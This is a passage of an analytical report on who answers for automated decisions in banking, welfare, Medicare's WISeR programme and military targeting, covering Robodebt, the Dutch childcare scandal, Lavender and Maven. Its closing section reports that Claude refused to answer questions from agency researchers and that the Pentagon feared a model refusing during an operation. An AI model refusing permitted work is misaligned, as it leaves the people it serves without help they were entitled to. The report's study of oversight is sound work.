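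A case about outsourcing shows how this might work for AI. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A technology company in the same corporate group had built and run the system. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether this supplier was ready, even though the supplier had given assurances. A manager who accepts a vendor's claims about a credit model without testing them could face the same criticism.

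Fines of this kind are rare, so most of the regime's effect must come from managers changing their behaviour in advance. In a 2020 review by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and the review had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. A better test would be whether banks corrected problems faster once a named manager was responsible for them.

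## Whether the same failures appear in welfare, tax and benefit agencies

A regulator can fine a bank's senior manager for a failure in her area, but no regulator can fine the official who runs a welfare system. That official answers to ministers, courts and auditors, and indirectly to voters. Some other differences between the state and a company make the state harder to hold to account.

| Difference | How it works | Likely effect on the state's accountability |
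|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An agency often has to explain an adverse decision, while a company must do so only in some areas, such as credit | Stronger |
| Judicial review | A court can declare a whole policy unlawful | Stronger |
| Elections | Voters can remove a government | Stronger, if enough of them care |
| Public records | Anyone can request internal documents | Stronger |
| No exit | A claimant can't choose a different welfare agency | Weaker |
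| Immunity | The state can block some lawsuits and prosecutions | Weaker |
| Coercive power | An agency can often take money from wages or tax refunds without suing first | Weaker |

Elections are probably the least reliable of these checks. People who wrongly lose benefits are a small minority, and promising to catch welfare cheats can win votes. Being unable to switch to another agency may also matter less than it seems, because a patient already in a nursing facility can't easily change insurers either.

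### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services built Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

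Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the rest, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The robodebt system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut her benefit by A$400. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, it calculates a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing. An expert who advised the official inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this mistake was especially likely for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

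Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work, and the number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients of the letter now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not respond, the debt was calculated from their average income.

As early as 2014, the government's own lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled against averaging while the scheme was running. The department did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have attracted more attention, so each ruling helped only the person who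 brought the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials misled his office about the legal advice.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then, it had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*. Other counts differ, and in a 2023 statement the Prime Minister of Australia referred to more than 500,000 victims. The government settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

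A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the robodebt scheme in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a passage calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, the commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, and in a sealed chapter referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

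Public accountability therefore produced a far more detailed record than exists for any of the corporate cases, but only years after officials had been warned, and individuals faced few consequences.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for childcare allowance for checks. The model gave applicants a higher risk score if they did not have Dutch nationality. It was one of several causes of the childcare allowance scandal. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of families who used the same childcare agency.

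Speed mattered less here than in Australia, since the model sent high-risk applications to employees instead of deciding them. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the employees received no explanation of the score. An employee who didn't know what had looked suspicious could hardly rule it out, and had to search the whole application for something wrong.

The parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often after the authority had already stopped paying. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her share of the costs, or who had submitted a document without a signature, could have to repay the allowance for the entire year. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. When parents asked for their files, the authority gave some of them pages with most of the text blacked out.

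The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her managers did not act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading, so a parent who appealed could lose even if her mistake was trivial.

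A Dutch parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, which in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

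By 2025, the government had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Each can receive at least €30,000, but many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Palmen has been the minister responsible for compensating them since December 2024.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which she had earned different amounts.

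MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer used. If she did not reply within about ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud, and in many cases no employee reviewed the finding. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe that amount plus a penalty of up to $8,000, with interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. A private lender would normally have to win a lawsuit first, which would require some evidence.

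The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had issued up to August 2015.

| Who made the finding | Number of cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

These figures don't show how much the employees helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, almost half of the findings that employees had handled were wrong, so involving a person was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

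Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review. It replaced its director in January 2017 and repaid about $21 million. But when claimants sought damages for other losses, such as bankruptcies, the state argued that they could not sue it for money. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

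### Opacity without a complex model

Averaging and a missed deadline are both easy to understand. Anyone who knew the rule could check the student's A$5,200 debt on paper, but the letters did not explain clearly that the government had averaged her income. The legal advice was inside the department, and the tribunal rulings from which she could have learned that she could win were not public. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came from secrecy, so a simpler model would not have removed it.

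The EU's AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and US federal AI policy has a similar exclusion. A system like Robodebt could therefore fall outside both, even if it wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people.

The Dutch model learned from data, so nobody could have read its reasons from a table. But the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families was simple, and judges had examined it many times. Cigna's PxDx, the list-based system whose denials doctors signed in batches, was similarly simple. The three agencies were more alike in how they treated people than in their technology. Each required people to disprove an accusation, and each had a financial or political reason to find more debts.

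### Courts that intervened earlier

In other cases, public law worked before the damage grew so large. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind it. They did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been difficult because people usually didn't know it had flagged them.

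The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew what it looked for. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The judges could not examine the model, so they did not find that it discriminated, but they held that a system this intrusive had to be transparent enough for someone to check it. The government did not appeal. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, gaps in the evidence have helped the company.

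The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the source code and other details as trade secrets. An expert for the teachers' union saw some of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores.

In May 2017, a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim under the constitutional right to due process, which limits how a public employer can dismiss staff. He reasoned that the teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong. He did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets, because the district could protect teachers' rights by not basing dismissals on scores nobody could check. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

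A private school could have used the same software without facing this claim, because the constitutional right binds only the state. That right is probably the clearest legal advantage people have against a public body, but using it still required a union with lawyers and an expert.

### WISeR, where companies decide for the state

In these cases, public officials used the systems themselves, so it is hard to separate the effects of public duties from the effects of the type of organisation. A closer comparison is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a US programme that began on 1 January 2026. Private companies in the programme use AI to help decide which treatments will be covered by Original Medicare, the part of Medicare that the government runs itself. Original Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance.

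The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose six vendors for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The vendors review 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. There is a reasonable case for checking some of these. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare's average payment for skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

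A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the contractors that normally process Medicare claims must follow the vendor's decision, though any refusal to pay formally comes from them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this arrangement in May 2026. GAO wrote in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors.

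A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS says AI does not make the final decision. UnitedHealth defends nH Predict in much the same way. CMS has not shown how long the clinicians spend on each case, so it is unclear whether their review is careful or nominal.

#### Paying a vendor for each denial

Medicare reimburses the ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR vendors a share of what it saves when they deny a request or claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A vendor loses the payment if the denial is overturned, and it can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the vendor bears the cost of each new review. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to vendors that score low on accuracy and timeliness.

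The reduction is only 5–10%, according to a reporting guide found by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records. Suppose a vendor earns $400 for denying a $2,000 procedure, and a low score reduces this to $360. If it wrongly denies 100 requests and doctors get 20 of them overturned, it still earns $28,800 from the other 80, minus the cost of its reviews. It would have earned nothing for approving all 100. CMS can also withhold pay or end the contract, and that threat may influence vendors more than the lower payment does.

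The safeguards work best for patients whose doctors persist. A vendor has little reason to deny a request that the doctor will resubmit until it is approved, but it profits from a wrongful denial if the doctor gives up. Appealing is also harder than resubmitting. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so a clinic that won't risk going unpaid can't appeal.

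HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that vendors could keep up to 25% of the savings and that CMS's own actuary warned they had an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. If so, the agency knew about the risk before it saw how vendors would respond.

#### The first months

CMS says vendors should answer requests within 72 hours, but records obtained by EFF show that one request had waited 83 days. Two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, approved 47% of requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. Private Medicare plans approve nursing facility requests at much higher rates, but those are different services, and CMS chose the services these vendors review because it suspected waste.

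Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors there still reported waiting weeks for an answer. For some patients, the harm came from missing paperwork and unfinished software, not from an AI system's judgment.

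CMS noticed many of these problems quickly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters the agency sent to four of the six vendors between January and March.

| Vendor and state | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
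| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon accepted responsibility, while Zyter blamed technical faults and a rushed start. CMS had set the timetable, so the vendors could fairly argue that the agency shared the blame. Responsibility was divided between buyer and supplier, much as it is when both are companies. But CMS wrote to its vendors within weeks, whereas Australian officials let Robodebt run for about four years after the first warnings.

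The public learned of the letters only on 27 October, because of EFF's lawsuit. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 pages that day, in addition to about 1,000 pages in September. EFF had sued in March, so it waited about six months for the first batch. In the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the court ordered broad disclosure more than two years after the plaintiffs sued, and only patients or their families could bring the case.

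Outsiders have nonetheless learned more about the programme than about its AI through public records law. The documents show contracts, payments and delays, but leave important questions about how the vendors' models work. Even members of Congress had to ask CMS for basic figures. In a June 2026 letter, Rep. DelBene and colleagues requested the number of approvals and denials in each state, waiting times and the rate of appeals (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

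#### Less treatment, but which treatment?

The first independent study, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first half of 2026, and the other WISeR services by 19.5%, relative to the rest of the country. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet need approval, so the programme probably caused the reductions.

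The study can't show whether patients needed the missing treatment. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports a reduction in injections of about 21% for January to March but only 9% for April to June. Part of the early reduction may have come from the backlog, and doctors may also have learned which requests would succeed. For the other services, the reduction barely changed, from 21% to 18%, so launch delays are a less convincing explanation.

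As with private insurers, a random sample of denials would show more. CMS audits its vendors' decisions, so it may already have some of this evidence and could publish it.

#### Congress and the voters

GAO also concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme, WISeR, to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the programme's announcement was only guidance. Hanson reports that the Senate then voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled, and a temporary spending law kept the programme running until at least 11 December 2026.

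Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which could change the outcome. But their voters were choosing on many issues and few would have known about WISeR, so the election does not show that voters wanted the programme ended.

### Rules for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor their performance. They must also train the staff who use them, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

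Agencies struggled to meet similar rules under the previous administration. In their inventories for 2024, they reported extensions of up to a year for about 200 systems that could affect people's rights or safety. An extension means that the agency was using the system, or planning to, without having completed the required safeguards, though not that the system was harmful.

The current rules also leave much to the agencies' judgment. An agency could argue that the principal basis for a denial is a clinician's review rather than the AI's output, much as a New York employer can decide that a hiring score is only one factor among several. Compliance can also be hard to check from outside, as WISeR shows. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' systems for accuracy and bias, but the records released by September did not make clear how those systems work. A status report dated 6 April 2026,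 three days after the deadline, described unfinished software at Innovaccer. That does not prove a violation, since the missing features may not have used AI.

### What public registers disclose

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, which companies rarely do voluntarily. UK government departments have to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The requirement also applies to tools that don't use AI, so it could cover a system as simple as Robodebt. But departments were slow to comply, and a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records by January 2025.

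The records can also omit information that an affected person needs. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on testing and overseeing AI in public services. The UK template calls for a description of how people can seek a review, but agencies can leave out the model's specification for some products they buy ready-made. A claimant could therefore learn that the agency uses a vendor's model but not which one.

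Readers may learn little about human oversight from even a complete record. Yorke had the same language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into topics under eight reasonable set-ups. A rule that sent low-confidence outputs to a person flagged 0.9% of them under one set-up and 41.0% under another. The confidence scores were imperfect, and sorting questions is very different from deciding benefits. But an agency could write "staff review uncertain cases" in its record under either set-up, and a reader could not tell whether staff saw almost none of the cases or two in five.

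UK records also name only the role accountable for a system, whereas a British bank must name an individual to its regulator. To learn who was in charge when an agency's system refused her, a claimant would have to find out separately who held the post at the time.

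## Whether the same failures appear in military and national security decisions

A claimant may struggle to find out who was in charge of the system that refused her a benefit. In an armed force, a commander normally approves an attack on a target, and that approval is recorded. But the record is often secret, and the people harmed usually have no way to appeal.

### From sensor data to an approved target

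A military decision-support system analyses information and recommends what to do, and a person can accept or reject the recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, mention uses from planning supplies to deciding which wounded soldiers need care first. The most serious use is choosing what to attack. Armed forces differ in the details, but the process is roughly this:

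1. Drones, satellites, intercepted calls and informants supply data.
2. Software combines the data, for example by detecting vehicles in images or linking a phone to a person.
3. The system scores each object or person by how closely it resembles known targets, and lists those above a threshold.
4. An analyst checks each candidate against other intelligence.
5. Staff estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, and a legal adviser may review the plan.
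6. A commander with authority over that kind of attack approves or rejects it.
7. A pilot or gun crew carries it out.

The threshold matters here as much as it does in lending. Suppose a system scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 1,800 (90%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Civilians on the list | 980 (1%) | 2,940 (3%) |
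| Share of the list who are civilians | 35% | 61% |

Even with the strict threshold, more than a third of the people on the list are civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. An analyst who knows only that the system wrongly flags 1% of civilians might think nearly every name is correct.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque system that mistakes an unarmed person for a threat. If the system only alerts a guard, the guard can check the video, see no weapon and do nothing. If the same system controls a weapon, it may fire before anyone can stop it. They accept that a human in the loop may lack the time or understanding to intervene. If the guard approves every alert without checking the video,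 the result is much the same as with an autonomous weapon.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of nominal human review in war is about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The allegations come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officials (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*).

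One of these anonymous sources described human staff as a "rubber stamp". According to Longreads (2024), the source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. Early in the war, officers did not have to check why Lavender had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. According to The Conversation, the magazine claimed that another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people on the list returned home, often to their families.

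The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked as militants. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes, because a wrongly marked man would pass. Twenty seconds is much longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on the average denial, but a lethal strike, unlike a denial, cannot be reversed.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army responded that the computer's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. This doesn't fully contradict the allegation, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has still formally made the decision. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required.

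If they are right, the important decision was where to set the threshold, and the senior officers who set it are mainly responsible for the errors. The army could settle part of the dispute by letting an independent investigator see how long officers spent on each target.

### Faster targeting in Ukraine and Iran

Recent cases are better evidence of speed than of careless review. Kahn and colleagues describe how Ukraine uses Delta, a system that combines battlefield data. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in 2025 that all levels of its forces had the system.

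The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. Before 2026, an army corps used it to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

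These figures show that the military can produce recommendations much faster, but not how carefully anyone reviews them. If 20 people each work eight hours a day, they have 160 hours in total. With 100 targets a day, they have 96 minutes for each one, which could allow a very thorough review if the software has already done the searching. With 1,000 targets a day, they have less than ten minutes. An investigator would therefore learn more from the number of targets per reviewer than from the assurance that a human decides.

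### Do soldiers defer to the machine?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to AI advice in a military task. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

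In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the differences are modest, and the percentages show how readily people follow AI advice rather than how often it leads them into error, because changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong.

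Kahn and colleagues looked at errors directly by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

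Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were all American. They also got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, though the estimates adjust for this.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answers. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 rounds with AI advice that one would expect from 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

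Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. In the experiment, this description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, and the cadets couldn't check it. Real operators would be sensible to trust such a description if it were true, but they also depend on what vendors and senior officers tell them about testing.

### The Patriot accidents

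During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including errors in automated identification and an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings.

On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none. With about a minute to decide and no working link to their headquarters, they fired, killing both airmen. Accepting the classification was a mistake, but the crew had little other information that could have shown them it was wrong, so this is not a clear case of automation bias.

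On 2 April, another Patriot system misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Officers ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. The same weapon can recommend a target or attack it without further approval, depending on a setting, and people may forget which setting is on.

People have also made deadly mistakes by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them.

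### What a commander answers for

The doctrine of command responsibility can make a commander criminally liable for war crimes committed by troops under her control. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires prosecutors to prove that she knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Under this doctrine, a commander is liable only if someone under her command commits a crime. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a house because a system has wrongly identified the owner as a fighter. If he honestly believed the system, he did not intend to attack civilians, so he may not have committed a war crime, and the software can't commit one. His commander may then have no crime to answer for, which is the clearest military example of a responsibility gap.

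Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with a crime of her own if she ordered the attack. They would normally have to prove that she meant to attack civilians or knew she was doing so. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), but lawyers dispute whether that is enough at the ICC. An opaque recommendation makes intent, knowledge and recklessness harder to prove. If the commander saw only a name and a high score, prosecutors can't show that she ignored a flaw in the reasoning behind the recommendation.

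They might do better by looking at the whole list of targets. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong. She can be 90% confident about any one target, but the chance that all 20 targets on a list are correct is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she approves a list of 100 without further checks, she can be almost certain that some of the targets are wrong, though she won't know which. Each attack on a wrong target might look like an honest mistake, while the decision to rely on the list looks reckless. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but they don't specify how much doubt is too much.

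In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and 42 people died. Military investigators found errors by the crew and by others on the ground, and the military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It did not prosecute anyone, and the general who presented the findings explained that the term "war crime" typically applies to intentional acts. AI played no part in the crew's mistake, but a crew that trusted a wrong AI recommendation could also argue that it had not meant to hit the wrong target.

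Despite these problems, a military hierarchy arguably assigns responsibility more clearly than a company does. Every unit has a commander, and rules of engagement specify who may approve which attack. Military law can also punish soldiers for neglecting their duties, even if they meant no harm. A bank employee who carelessly approves refusals might lose her job, but she is unlikely to end up in court.

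Even when it is clear who approved an attack, that person may not have been able to recognise the error. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures might call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Discipline could make this worse, because a soldier has less freedom than a bank employee to ignore a procedure she doubts. The engineers who built the system are usually outside the chain of command.

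### Classified evidence

A company that claims trade secrecy may still have to show its system to a judge or regulator. Governments have stronger grounds to refuse if the information is classified, meaning officials have decided its release could harm national security. US public records law exempts classified information. In a lawsuit, the US government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, even if the case can't continue without it.

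Military and security agencies often have stronger reasons for secrecy than lenders do. If fighters learned that a system flagged people who often changed phones, they could keep the same phone and remain just as dangerous. But an overall error rate would help them little, and governments tend to keep that secret too.

Military investigators, inspectors general and members of the relevant legislative committees can see some classified material but often can't publish what they learn. Journalists, UN investigators and the ICC depend more on witnesses, physical evidence and leaks. +972 could hardly have reported on Lavender without its anonymous sources, but their anonymity makes the claims difficult for others to check.

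Outsiders can sometimes prove an official account wrong. On 29 August 2021, a US drone attack in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military at first said it had stopped a planned bombing. The New York Times used security camera footage and interviews to show that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker. The military admitted its mistake a week later but did not discipline anyone. A later lawsuit under public records law forced it to release its video of the attack.

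### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The Defense Department last revised Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cite it as national policy in May 2026. The directive allows these weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt from this review.

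The directive is about weapons, so it doesn't clearly cover a system that only recommends targets. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader but non-binding US declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under the declaration, governments should train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias.

Governments have made stronger promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is a treaty, and a later government could abandon them.

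Human control also helps only if someone has the time and information to doubt a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because his knowledge of nuclear strategy led him to expect many more missiles in a real attack. The system did not take that into account.

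### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over who may set limits on military use of the company's Claude models. The department already used the models in classified systems. Al Jazeera reported that these uses included the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

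The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The two positions on weapons did conflict, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. They relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and two law firm analyses, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply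 Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August | 25 September |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because contract talks had failed |
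| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The appeals court gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited.

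The court also accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Opacity is a problem for the buyer here, because the department can't rule out a refusal at a critical moment by inspecting the model. Removing the limits from the contract would not fully solve this, because a vendor can't predict everything its model will do either.

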